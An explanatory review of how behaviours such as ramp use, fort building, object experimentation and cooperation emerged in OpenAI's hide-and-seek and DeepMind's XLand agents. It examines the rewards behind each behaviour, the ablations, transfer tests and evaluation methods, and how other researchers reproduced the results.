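An agent whose goal is to be near a purple cube earns about 800 points of ordinary reward but only 1 point of self reward if it arrives at step 100 and stays until step 900. If it instead steps away from the cube and back, so that its goal switches between met and unmet every ten steps, it earns about 400 points of ordinary reward and about 80 of self reward. Switching makes the agent much better at self reward-play even though it does much worse at the task.

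At each change, the algorithm also sets the discount factor to 0, so later rewards don't count towards the return of earlier actions. With the usual factor of 0.99, a change k steps away is worth 0.99ᵏ, or 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.37 at 100. The agent gains by making the next change as soon as it can and has no reason to prepare for the one after that.

Stooke and colleagues compare self reward-play to a contest in which one player tries to satisfy the goal and the other tries to undo it, except that the same agent plays both sides in turn within a single episode. They also relate it to asymmetric self-play, in which one agent, Alice, changes the world and another, Bob, has to reverse or reproduce what she did.

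The reason for using it was that ordinary reward can discourage agents from touching things. XLand agents don't observe their reward, so an agent that moves an object may spoil a state that was earning points without its knowledge. Suppose the agent's goal holds half the time and it can't tell when. If moving a certain object always breaks a goal that holds, but satisfies an unmet one only 5% of the time, moving the object cuts the chance that the goal holds from 50% to 2.5%. An agent trained on ordinary reward should leave the object alone. Under self reward-play, the same move changes the state of the goal 52.5% of the time, while doing nothing never changes it, so the agent should move the object. (The percentages are invented.)

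Even so, self reward-play did not reward experimenting as such. In the puzzle with three cubes, going from one wrong arrangement to another would earn nothing under either objective. An agent would get its first point of self reward only when it found the right arrangement, so the search would still be a means to reward. Nor did self reward-play reward novelty, since the fiftieth change was worth as much as the first. It rewarded agents for changing the state of their goal, which often meant handling objects, so the claim that experimentation emerged from play across many games needs qualifying.

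### What later generations inherited

Self reward-play made agents good at reaching their goals at least once. The best agent after two generations obtained some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but its scores were less impressive. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by an estimate of what the best available mix of trained agents could achieve. The agent's median normalised score was 79%, and its 10th-percentile score was 23%.

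From the third generation on, agents trained on ordinary reward. By the end of the fifth, participation had risen only slightly, to 95%, while the median score had reached 112% and the 10th percentile 82%. So the agent could already get some reward on most tasks before it learned to keep getting it.

The early agents' habits could survive the change of objective because each new generation partly imitated the previous one for its first 4 billion steps, though only on steps that followed an unrewarded state. Stooke and colleagues call this "exploration distillation".

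It matters most for the third generation that agents copied their teacher only in unrewarded states, because that teacher had learned to undo its own successes. Copying it everywhere would have taught the new agents to break up a correct arrangement as soon as they had made it. The restriction could let them learn the searching without the undoing. The final agent shuffles the cubes until the goal holds and then stops, which may combine a habit that began under self reward-play with restraint learned from ordinary reward.

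Self reward-play may deserve less credit. Its four billion steps are only 2% of the 200 billion that DeepMind reports for an agent in the last generation, and three generations in a row trained on ordinary reward. If shuffling objects had regularly reduced those agents' reward, they should have stopped doing it. But an agent that is receiving no reward has no current reward to lose by throwing objects around, so ordinary training would give it little reason to drop the habit and would reinforce it whenever a throw happened to help.

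The agent also had direct help in learning when to stop. At every step of training, the algorithm corrected the network's predictions about whether the relations in its goal held. If the goal was to have a black cube near a purple one, the network learned from labelled examples to predict whether the cubes were near each other. Stooke and colleagues note that this shaped the network's internal representations without directly changing its actions. Training also used a second value estimate that received the reward from the previous step, and the algorithm pulled the agent's own estimate and this better-informed one towards each other. Neither method rewarded stopping, but the designers did train the agent to recognise success, so it would be misleading to say that it learned this from reward alone.

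### Did any ablation measure experimentation?

Stooke and colleagues ran an ablation of self reward-play, removing it to find out what it contributed, but they measured participation. With the full method, agents reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell considerably as the researchers removed task selection, the zero discount and self reward-play in turn. With all three removed, the agent learned nothing useful.

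Their other ablations measured scores. One set removed parts of the method used for the third generation, and another compared the fifth generation with a fourth generation that had kept training. Neither measured how often agents rearranged objects, whether they avoided arrangements that had already failed, or whether they stopped after succeeding. An agent can obtain reward in more tasks because it walks better, sees better or handles objects more readily, so a rise in participation can't show that it experiments more.

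The ablations based on the third generation also can't separate the effects of the two objectives. Every agent in these ablations, including those trained without some other part of the method, began by imitating a teacher from self reward-play. There was no equally capable agent without such a teacher for comparison.

To find out where the experimentation came from, the researchers could have trained one line of agents with self reward-play and another without it until both obtained reward in the same share of tasks. Without this matching, one line might leave the cubes alone simply because its agents were too weak to carry them. The researchers could then have given both lines the cube puzzle and counted the rearrangements. If both lines rearranged the cubes equally often, ordinary reward would be enough to explain the behaviour. If only the first line did so, an exploration reward would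 explain much more of the experimentation than DeepMind suggested in its announcement.

### Rewarding novelty instead of competition

The main hide-and-seek training had no exploration reward comparable to self reward-play. But Baker and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic motivation, which rewards agents for reaching new or poorly predicted states, could get agents to use objects without competition.

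Their first method was count-based exploration. The program records how often it has met each state and pays

novelty reward = 0.1 ÷ √N

where N is the number of visits to that state. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so an agent does best by going where it has seldom been. To count states at all, the program has to decide when two moments are alike. It divides each continuous measurement, such as a box's position along one wall, into 30 ranges and combines the results into a compressed description.

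The researchers tried three descriptions of the state. The first contained only the positions of the boxes on the floor, the second added their rotation and velocity, and the third contained everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. The experiments with the first two descriptions used a single agent, and those with the third used one to three.

Agents moved themselves and the boxes most when the state description contained only box positions. They moved less as the description included more detail, and box movement fell especially sharply. This is probably largely because the number of possible states grew. Before compression, a single box has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions. If rotation adds one more number and velocity two, the box has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible states. An agent can then find new states by turning a box on the spot or pushing it at a different speed. With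 the full description, it can find them without touching a box.

The second method, random network distillation, is meant for rich observations. One network with fixed random settings turns each state into a list of 64 numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The agent's reward is the squared prediction error, which shrinks as the second network is trained on similar states, so unfamiliar states give more reward. With the full description, this method worked slightly better than counting.

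Baker and colleagues conclude that count-based exploration, unlike self-play, needs a person to choose the interesting features of a complex world in advance. With the simplest description of the world, OpenAI explains, agents had an incentive only to move boxes to new positions, which comes close to an explicit reward for moving boxes. The most active novelty-seeking agents were therefore the ones whose behaviour the designers had specified most directly.

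Dharna and colleagues collected a case of the same difficulty in another game. A developer named Whidden rewarded a Pokémon agent for seeing screens that differed from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room quickly, then stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new. Dharna and colleagues warn that giving an agent a more abstract description of the scene may only move the problem to that level. They still expect agents to need some form of curiosity for hard exploration problems.

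In the hide-and-seek comparison, movement is a rough measure of useful interaction, since an agent that keeps pushing a box around moves it further than one that locks it in a doorway. The measurements also compare the novelty-seeking agents only with one another, and the comparison with the hide-and-seek agents rests on watching what the agents did. OpenAI describes the novelty-seeking agents as moving objects in a seemingly undirected way, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. But the novelty-seeking agents had no use for shelters, because they had no one to hide from.

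The conditions differed too. The novelty-seeking agents started in one quarter of the arena, so that they would have new places to reach, and they used the training settings from hide-and-seek, which may not have suited them. Both the state and the number of agents changed between the second description and the third. The experiments support the paper's modest conclusion that competition "may scale better" in complex worlds. They don't show that novelty rewards in general fail there, or that adding one to hide-and-seek would have been useless.

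XLand also shows that agents in a complex world can benefit from an exploration reward. In hide-and-seek, a hider gets +1 or −1 on every scored step, so even clumsy play produces better and worse results for the algorithm to compare. But an XLand agent gets 0 until its whole goal holds, which may never happen by chance. Self reward-play eases this problem. It also avoids the trap in the Pokémon game, because only changes that affect the goal earn reward, so animated flowers would earn nothing unless the goal involved them.

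### The rewards behind the four behaviours

In the table, "shared" means reward that teammates or players with a common goal receive together. "Exploration-based" covers self reward-play and habits that later agents may have copied from agents trained with it.

| Behaviour | Explicit | Instrumental | Shared | Exploration-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using ramps | No | Yes: a ramp gives seekers a view of the hiders, or takes an XLand agent to its target | Yes for seekers; in XLand only when players have a common goal | None in hide-and-seek; possible in XLand through inherited habits of moving objects |
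| Locking boxes and ramps | No | Yes: locks delay seekers or keep them out | Yes: all hiders gain when the team stays hidden | No, apart from the small general bonus for varied actions |
| Experimenting with objects | No, though designers trained the network to recognise when its goal held | Yes: the search can end in a state that earns reward | Only when players have a common goal | Yes in the first two generations, for changing the state of the goal; later generations may have inherited the habit |
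| Cooperating | No | Yes: dividing the work helps hiders, and avoiding conflict can help an XLand agent reach its own goal | Yes for hiders and AdA pairs; in the 2021 XLand games only when players had a common goal | None aimed at cooperation |

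## How did the researchers establish what the agents could do?

Hide-and-seek rewards agents according to who can see whom, so a team's score doesn't show whether its members can build a fort or climb a ramp. Baker and colleagues note that evaluation is difficult whenever training doesn't directly reward the behaviour it produces. They used scores, traces of single episodes, statistics about boxes and ramps, and five tests outside the game. The agents look much more capable inside hide-and-seek than outside it.

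### What scores leave out

In a game between two opposing teams, reward shows only which team is ahead. Ratings such as Elo, which chess players use, can show more, because they compare a player with a whole pool of others, including its own earlier versions. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score against that player is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A checkpoint rated 200 points above an older one should therefore beat it about 76% of the time. If both teams improve equally fast, their ratings rise while the reward curve stays flat.

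A higher rating doesn't show what has improved. Seekers could gain 200 points by learning to climb ramps or just by searching rooms faster. A single rating also can't represent strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Agents can earn similar scores while behaving differently, even in very simple tasks. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, trained three agents that earned reward for climbing any of three hills, and repeated the training 50 times. In two of the runs the agents ended with similar returns, but two of the three agents had settled on different hills. This difference could not be seen in the reward because every hill counted as a success.

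The score percentiles that Stooke and colleagues used in XLand show how evenly an agent performs across many tasks, but not how it goes about any of them. To find that out, the researchers had to watch the agent in probe tasks and examine its network.

### Traces and object statistics

For each of the six stages of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues published a series of snapshots from one episode. In the box-surfing episode, a lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall, but the seeker surfs in on a square box. Snapshots like these show the order of events, which an average over many games can't, and prove that the strategy worked at least once.

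A clip of seekers surfing on a box doesn't show how often they use the strategy. If seekers surfed in only one game in 1,000, a researcher who looked through 1,000 games would have a 63% chance of finding at least one example. DeepMind's clips of the XLand agent climbing a ledge don't show how often it does this either.

To follow behaviour over the whole of training, Baker and colleagues recorded the furthest distance that any box or ramp moved, with separate figures for the preparation phase. They also counted how many boxes and ramps were in a locked state at the end of preparation and at the end of the episode. They did this for three training runs. Several stages left a visible mark on these statistics, although other behaviour could have produced similar changes:

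| Stage | Change in the statistics | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Fort building | Hiders move and lock boxes much more during preparation | Locking boxes in places where they block nothing |
| Ramp use | Ramps move more after preparation | Dragging ramps around without climbing them |
| Box surfing | Boxes move slightly more after preparation | Pulling loose boxes out of the way |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation | Building larger forts |

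The movement figures don't show direction, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A ramp that a seeker drags eight metres towards a fort counts the same as one it drags eight metres away. The figures also cover only the object that moved furthest, so an episode in which one box moves eight metres gives the same result as one in which nine boxes do.

The traces and statistics are more convincing together, because the traces show what agents do with a ramp and the statistics show roughly when in training they began to move ramps more. They are good evidence for the order of the stages but weaker evidence for how reliably agents carry out each strategy, since average ramp movement can rise from long drags in a few games or short drags in many.

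Neither kind of evidence shows that the agents act with a purpose. To test whether hiders lock ramps because seekers might use them, the researchers could have put some ramps behind a wall that seekers couldn't get past. If hiders still went out of their way to reach and lock those ramps, they would be acting from habit, but if they locked only the ramps seekers could reach, they would be responding to the threat.

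### Automatic methods

Later researchers have found ways to measure directly how often agents show a behaviour, so readers can tell a regular tactic from a lucky episode. For example, *Co-Evolving Complexity*, a 2025 paper on a game between attackers and defenders, defines four signature behaviours in advance and counts how often trained and random agents show them, averaged over 100 runs. The trained defenders learned, among other behaviours, to spread out across several lanes when they faced more than one threat.

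But someone has to think of a behaviour before a program can count it. Box surfing surprised the designers of hide-and-seek, so it wouldn't have been on a list of behaviours to count. Comparing trained agents with random ones is also a weak test, because defenders that each went to the nearest attacker might spread out without coordinating.

Clustering methods need no such list. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried one on policies that OpenAI had released from four stages of hide-and-seek: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 episodes from each policy, with two hiders and two seekers, and mixed all 400 without their labels. Their program compressed each episode into lists of numbers, one for the group's joint behaviour and one for each agent. It then had to reproduce the agents' actions from the individual lists and the state of the game. Episodes with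 similar behaviour tend to get similar lists, because reproducing them takes similar information. The program received no rewards and had no access to the agents' networks.

The resulting clusters matched OpenAI's labels well. The clusters for fort building and ramp defence were slightly closer to each other than those for ramp use and ramp defence, although ramp use came between fort building and ramp defence in training. The researchers suggest this is because seekers have trouble finding the hiders in both.

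The match is useful independent support for the stages, since the program did not use the labels. However, each episode is labelled by the policy that produced it, so an episode from the ramp-use policy is labelled "ramp use" even if no agent touches the ramp. The match therefore shows that the four policies play differently, but not that the program can detect ramp use. A person still has to watch the episodes in a cluster to find out what they have in common.

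It also helps to know when an agent does something. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a study of agents that forage in unfamiliar arenas. The researchers grouped the agents' movements without labels, then checked what was happening when each group of movements occurred. The groups differed in how strongly they were associated with predators, eating and the agent's uncertainty about its position. A similar analysis of hide-and-seek could test whether hiders lock more boxes when a ramp is within the seekers' reach.

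Agents built on language models leave written records, which other language models can classify. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes a method in which a model divides each turn into observation, thought and action, picks out the passages that indicate a behaviour, and labels them from a fixed codebook. Here too, an unexpected behaviour may not fit any of the labels.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for behaviours that nobody had listed. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and passed its transcripts through a separate model. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to find patterns that changed during training.

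The researchers compared a training run that succeeded with one that didn't. The rewards looked alike until the ninth batch of games, but the features began to differ at the sixth. A single feature accounted for this difference, and it showed that the agent in the successful run was learning to use the command that ends a phase of the game. Two runs are too few to establish how often such early warnings occur, but the comparison shows that a skill can appear before it affects the score.

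Using this method, the researchers also found that the agent wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The agent did earn 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, and it had learned to send duplicates. An unrewarded behaviour can thus be a by-product of a similar rewarded one.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether people could use the program's descriptions. They gave 32 volunteers pairs of short passages and asked which came from later in training, with and without a description of what had changed. A description of how the agent divided the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. A description of switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several of the passages contained no foreign language. A plausible description of a behaviour can therefore mislead people when they apply it to new examples,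 as could labels for stages of hide-and-seek.

### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues expected that watching agents and designing statistics would become impractical in more complex worlds, so they proposed testing what agents had learned by giving them new tasks. For example, if hide-and-seek teaches a general ability to move objects, an agent trained on it should learn a building task faster than an untrained one.

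The researchers wrote five tests for a single agent, using the same actions and types of object as hide-and-seek. They compared the hide-and-seek policy with an untrained network and with a policy pretrained by count-based exploration, which rewards reaching rarely visited states. In four of the tests, they trained all three further on the task. They ran each comparison three times, except for construction from a blueprint, which they ran six times because the results varied more.

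**Object counting.** The agent is fixed in place and watches six boxes move left or right until they disappear behind walls. Much later, a small classifier predicts from the agent's memory how many went each way. The researchers trained only the classifier and left the policy unchanged, so the test measures what the memory already holds. They attached the same kind of classifier to a network with random weights as an untrained baseline. If each box is equally likely to go either way, a classifier that always predicts three will be right 31% of the time.

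In the lock-and-return task, the agent has 120 steps to find a box among six connected rooms, lock it and go back to where it started. It earns points for locking the box, plus one point for every step it spends at the starting place with the box locked. A smaller reward for getting closer to its current target makes the task easier to learn.

**Sequential lock.** Four boxes lie in three rooms without doors, so the agent has to use ramps to move between rooms. It must lock the boxes in a hidden order, and a box won't lock out of turn. An agent that remembers which boxes have just failed to lock needs seven attempts on average to lock all four. An agent that picks at random among the unlocked boxes needs ten, which is hard to fit into 120 steps.

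**Construction from a blueprint.** The agent has eight cubic boxes and has to put one on each of one to four marked sites. At every step, its reward depends on the distance between each corner of a site and the corners of the boxes. For corner i of a site, the program calculates

dᵢ = Σ dᵢⱼ e^(−1.5 dᵢⱼ) ÷ Σ e^(−1.5 dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance to box corner j, and both sums run over all the box corners. This is an average in which the nearest corners count most. With one corner 1 metre away and another 3 metres away, it comes to about 1.1. The program averages this figure over all the site corners and multiplies it by 0.05. (As published, the formula would reward the agent for keeping boxes away from the sites, so it presumably lacks a minus sign.) When every site has a box in place, the agent earns another three points per site and the episode ends.

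**Shelter construction.** This test resembles building a fort more than the other four do. The agent has to surround a cylinder with three elongated boxes and five cubic ones in an empty room. The program sends 100 rays from the walls towards the cylinder, and the agent loses 0.001 points per step for each ray that hits it. If the cylinder stayed fully exposed for all 150 steps, the agent would lose 15 points.

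Baker and colleagues also tested policies from each of the six stages. In the table, "both baselines" means the untrained network and the policy trained by count-based exploration.

| Test | Hide-and-seek policy against the baselines | Policies from different stages |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Slightly worse than count-based exploration | Stage 1 far better than any later stage |
| Lock and return | Slightly better than both baselines | Better at every stage; stage 6 scores 20% above stage 1 |
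| Sequential lock | Slightly better than both baselines | Better as training goes on |
| Construction from a blueprint | Slightly better than both baselines | Little relation to stage |
| Shelter construction | Same final reward as the untrained network, but slightly slower to learn | Little relation to stage |

Baker and colleagues describe the differences as not drastic. With three runs, a standard 90% confidence interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so small advantages are hard to tell from chance. However, for the four tests without ramps, the researchers also removed the ramps from the count-based policies' earlier training, which probably favoured those policies by making their training more like the tests.

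The improvement on lock and return is the clearest sign of a general ability that grew during hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues attribute it to better memory, but the score also depends on speed. Leaving aside the reward for getting closer, an agent that returns with 50 steps left earns 55 points, about 20% more than the 46 points earned by one that returns with 41 steps left. The later policies may remember the starting place better, or they may just move through rooms more efficiently.

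### Why fort building didn't carry over

By the last stage, agents had built forts in hundreds of millions of games, but in the shelter construction test they learned to enclose a cylinder more slowly than a network trained from scratch. OpenAI describes fort building as a "latent skill" that the agents have but can't adapt to other contexts with only a little further training.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills are entangled. The network may have learned a single routine in which fetching a box depends on the time left, the position of the doorway and the presence of teammates, rather than a separate ability to put a box where it blocks the view. Changing one part of the routine could disrupt the rest. They distinguish reusing features, such as a good internal description of where the boxes are, from reusing skills, which is harder. They think the three tests on which training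 on hide-and-seek helped required reusing only features.

The stage 1 policies support this account. They had no experience building forts, yet they did about as well on both construction tasks as the later policies. So whatever advantage hide-and-seek gave on the blueprint task can't have depended much on experience building forts or using ramps.

A comparison among the agents trained to seek novelty suggests that the tests were sensitive enough to detect building skills, at least for shelter construction. The agents rewarded only for new box positions had learned to move boxes best, and they also did better on shelter construction, lock and return, and sequential lock. On the blueprint task, the more skilled agents improved faster at first but may have been more likely to fail later.

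The test setup may still have hidden some of what the hide-and-seek agents could do. Before further training, the researchers reset the last layer of each policy to random values, which removed part of the connection between the network's representation of a scene and its actions. An agent could therefore keep useful features but lose some of the skill that used them.

The missing parts of the game may also have affected the agent's behavior. A policy trained on hide-and-seek takes information about the preparation phase as input, and the researchers set this input to zero. If zero meant that no preparation time was left, the agent was in a situation where hiders normally stay inside a finished fort. The researchers could have checked this by setting the input to its value at the start of preparation and seeing whether the agent began to build.

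The shelter also differs from most forts, which hiders build around themselves, often in a room that needs only a box or two to close it. In the test, the agent has to surround something else, without the walls of a room to help. A policy that usually places boxes next to an existing wall might first have to unlearn that habit, which an untrained network doesn't have.

### More hiders, ramps and boxes

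Baker and colleagues also changed hide-and-seek itself without retraining the agents. They tried games with four to six hiders instead of at most three, with three or four ramps instead of two, or with more than nine boxes. The hiders' reward fell only gradually as the number of hiders or ramps increased, and hardly fell with more boxes.

Because hiders score as a team, a larger team should earn somewhat less reward even if each member plays equally well. If each hider independently stayed out of view 95% of the time, a team of three would be completely hidden 86% of the time and a team of six only 74%. The average reward per step would fall from 0.71 to 0.47.

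The reward could also make the hiders look more adaptable than they are. The seekers face the same unfamiliar arena, and the same network controls them. If extra boxes confuse both teams equally, the hiders' reward may barely change. To separate the effects on each team, the researchers could have reported how often the hiders finished a fort and how often the seekers got into one.

Even so, these results show that the agents had not memorised what to do with particular numbers of objects. A team that had learned to lock exactly two ramps should have done much worse with four. The agents can adapt a strategy to a somewhat larger version of the game, but that is a much smaller change than a new goal in an empty room.

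### Tool use, intention and understanding

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about what counts as tool use. *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, by philosophers Gianmaria Dani and Grant Ramsey (2025), reviews the dispute and says the usual point of reference is a definition by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck (2011), whose book Baker and colleagues also cite. Under this definition, an animal uses a tool when it uses an external object to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself more efficiently. The animal must hold and directly manipulate the object during or before use, and it must be responsible for the object's "proper and effective orientation".

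A seeker that drags a ramp to a wall and climbs it meets these conditions, because it positions the ramp and uses it to change its own position. A seeker that surfs on a box also meets them. The XLand agent's slab is a harder case, because if the slab landed against the ledge by luck, the agent was hardly responsible for its orientation.

Building a fort may be construction rather than tool use. As Dani and Ramsey note, Shumaker and colleagues use "construction" for objects that an animal links together into something useful and fairly permanent, which it doesn't then hold or manipulate as a whole. A fort of several locked boxes is more like a bird's nest than a stick that an ape uses to reach food. Dragging a ramp out of the seekers' reach doesn't fit the definition of tool use well either, since the hider isn't using the ramp to act on anything else. Building forts and moving ramps away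 count as tool use only under a broader definition.

None of these definitions requires the animal to understand why the tool works. This supports a common-sense reply to sceptics. The researchers claimed that the agents use objects in ways that serve their goals, and the agents plainly do. Stooke and colleagues make a similarly modest claim when they call the XLand agent's habits "emergent heuristic behaviours", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works.

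The reply succeeds, but if tool use requires no understanding, then finding it tells us little about an agent's other abilities. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment in which Teschke and colleagues (2011) gave four problems to woodpecker finches that use tools, woodpecker finches that don't, and a related species that doesn't. The researchers expected the tool users to learn faster, but these birds did no better on the tasks about physical objects and excelled on only one general learning task. The result was similar for the hide-and-seek agents, whose policies from before they built their first forts did as well on construction as policies from after.

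Describing agents in richer psychological terms requires stronger evidence. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina (2019) do not object to terms such as "memory" and "learning", which are either well established in computing or broad enough to apply to machines. They urge caution with terms that psychologists have long debated, such as "agency", "perception" and "theory of mind". Careless use can confuse researchers in different fields and suggest that a system has moral or intellectual standing. It can also make people overlook ways of processing information that have no counterpart in animals.

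Shevlin and Halina's main example is a network that learned to predict how other agents would behave in a simple grid world. It passed a false-belief test, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. But it had trained only on other agents' behaviour, and Shevlin and Halina say that psychologists would call this behaviour reading rather than attributing mental states. They value the result because it shows that a system can pass the test this way. They also warn that knowing how a machine works doesn't settle which psychological terms apply to it, since researchers still disagree about what processes underlie those abilities in people.

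Similar behaviour can also have different origins. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes one-on-one games of hide-and-seek between agents built on foundation models, large networks pretrained on data from the web. Their strategies resembled the milestones OpenAI's agents reached in 2019. Unlike those agents, they already had general knowledge of objects and tools, and they carried lessons from one round to the next. A label such as "fort building" fits both cases but doesn't show whether the agents reason in the same way.

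Baker and colleagues' statement that hiders "intentionally modify their environment" therefore goes further than their claim about tool use. "Intentionally" could mean only that the hiders' actions depend on what those actions achieve. The zero-shot tests fit that reading, since the hiders cope with more ramps and boxes than they had practised with. But the failure to transfer fort building is a reason not to read more into the word, because someone who built a barricade understanding that it blocks the view should find it easier to shield a cylinder.

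Object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, raises a similar problem. Baker and colleagues designed the counting test to find out whether the agents had a sense of it. Policies from stage 1 did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability. Children don't lose object permanence when they learn to build things, so a simpler explanation is that the network's memory stopped keeping track of how many boxes had gone each way because this no longer helped the agents win.

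## Under what training conditions do the behaviours appear, and have others reproduced them?

Baker and colleagues found that the six-stage sequence in hide-and-seek was fairly robust as long as the arena varied between episodes, but it stopped early when they removed the walls or trained with small batches. A later team, which included one of the original authors, reproduced the first four stages in a small arena. Other researchers have obtained individual behaviours after changing the game or its rewards.

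### Walls, boxes and team sizes

In the standard game, the team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls all vary at random. Baker and colleagues reduced this variation step by step while keeping the batch size constant:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
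| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

All the stages still appeared when the team size and the boxes did not vary, as long as the walls remained. Without walls, at least two stages were lost. In two of the three one-against-one games without walls, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts.

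Baker and colleagues present these results as evidence that randomness helps skills emerge, but an arena without walls is also harder to build in. A hider near a room can close it with one or two boxes, while a hider on an open floor has to surround itself with boxes in 96 steps. Three hiders can share that work, which may be why team size mattered only when there were no walls. A game with the same walls in every episode would help separate the effect of randomness from the effect of building difficulty.

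The simpler game with a single corner room, which Baker and colleagues call the quadrant environment, comes close to this. Its inner walls never move, and only the position of its one or two doors changes. Two cubic boxes start inside the room, one ramp starts inside or outside it, and the seekers always start outside. The agents still went through the first four stages, so these don't seem to require varied walls. The quadrant provides little evidence about the last two stages, because once the hiders have pulled the ramp into the room, the seekers have nothing they can use to climb onto a box.

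In the quadrant, unlike in the main game, agents also lose reward if they take an object out of the arena. One term of the reward therefore does concern objects, but it only discourages removing them.

The comparison of arenas doesn't include the length of each training run. In the standard game, box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, so agents that stopped at four stages might have reached later ones with more training.

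The main result rests on three training runs. Even if all three reached the last stage, the true success rate could be well below 100%, since a 50% rate would still produce three successes in a row one time in eight. The order of the stages has more support, because the first four also appeared in the same order in the quadrant and in a version with food. But part of that order is inevitable, because hiders have little reason to lock ramps away before seekers use them.

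### The cost of reaching ramp defence

With default settings, the agents reached ramp defence, the fourth stage, after 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps). This took 34 hours, at about 260,000 steps per second.

The default training batch contains 64,000 ten-step chunks of play, or 640,000 steps. Larger batches made training much faster because the system needed fewer updates. Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks barely changed the number of episodes the agents needed, but with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks they never reached the fourth stage.

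One possible reason is that small batches often miss rare successes. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one chunk in 10,000 shows a seeker getting over a wall with a ramp. A batch of 64,000 chunks then contains about six examples on average, while a batch of 8,000 contains none about 45% of the time and so gives the seekers no evidence that climbing works. Small batches also make each update noisier, and a lower learning rate might have compensated for that, so 32,000 chunks isn't necessarily a minimum for other training setups.

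Training also depended on letting the value function see the full state of the game. When Baker and colleagues limited the value function to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never got past ramp use, the third stage.

Ramp defence may be especially hard to learn with a limited value function. A hider locks a ramp at the edge of the arena, then turns away to build a fort elsewhere. The ramp's position still affects how much reward the hider can expect, but the ramp is no longer in the value function's input, so the function has to rely on memory. The experiment shows only what the agents learned in a fixed amount of training, and more training might have overcome this difficulty.

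The attention layer was less important. When Baker and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network that pooled the information about all the objects, agents needed more episodes to reach ramp defence but slightly less time, because each step required less computation.

### Adding food

The first four stages also appeared in the version with fixed food pellets. Food consumption fell while the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders began to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned ramp defence.

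In the version with moving food, the size of the central square where pellets could appear affected what the hiders built and how much training they needed. The game had three hiders, two seekers and eight elongated boxes in an empty arena without outer walls.

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | Share of the arena's area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.8% | Fort around the whole square after about 15 billion steps |
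| 1/5 | 4% | The same fort after about 45 billion steps |
| 1/4 | 6.25% | Small fort for the hiders, who ignored the food |

Changing the rule from a sixth to a fifth lengthened the square's perimeter by only 20% but tripled the training the agents needed. Changing it from a fifth to a quarter lengthened the perimeter by another 25%, and the hiders never built the large fort.

### What XLand training needed

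DeepMind's researchers also removed parts of the XLand training method, but they measured participation and scores, not how often agents built ramps, experimented or cooperated. In the early generations, removing task selection and self reward-play considerably reduced participation.

The later tests resembled the third generation of training, and each agent trained for 20 billion steps. The researchers compared the agents' scores at the 10th percentile of tasks, which show how well an agent does on tasks it finds difficult:

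- Replacing population training with eight agents that trained separately lowered the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler network lowered the score by about another 30%.
- Removing task selection while keeping everything else lowered the score by about 65%.

Removing task selection alone left 35% of the original score. Removing both population training and the goal-attention module would leave 56% (0.8 × 0.7) if their losses compound, so choosing suitable tasks mattered more than the other two combined.

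In a third comparison, the researchers kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, which had started by imitating the fourth generation's best agent. The fifth generation overtook the fourth, even after both had trained for the same total time, so starting again with a teacher helped more than continuing to train the fourth generation.

The researchers could have run the weakened agents on the hand-written probe tasks to find out which parts of the method a particular behaviour depended on.

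### Learning to use a ramp on a desktop computer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, reproduced ramp use on a single desktop machine. They trained one seeker by rewarding it for getting into a closed corner room that contained a hider with a fixed policy. The seeker could enter only by using a ramp.

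The VACL method begins with easy versions of a task. Here, the ramp starts right beside the wall and the seeker starts next to the ramp. Once the seeker reliably solves one version, VACL creates new ones with slightly different starting positions, so the problems gradually become harder.

After 25 million steps, the seeker's success rate averaged 99.7% over three runs. With starting positions chosen at random, the rate was only about 15% and varied greatly between runs. The best competing curriculum method reached 77%.

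In the original game, the seekers began using ramps about 75 million episodes after the hiders began building forts. That is 18 billion steps, or 720 times as many as VACL needed. But the VACL seeker had one task and an opponent with a fixed policy, while OpenAI's agents were also learning to hide, chase and build against opponents that kept changing.

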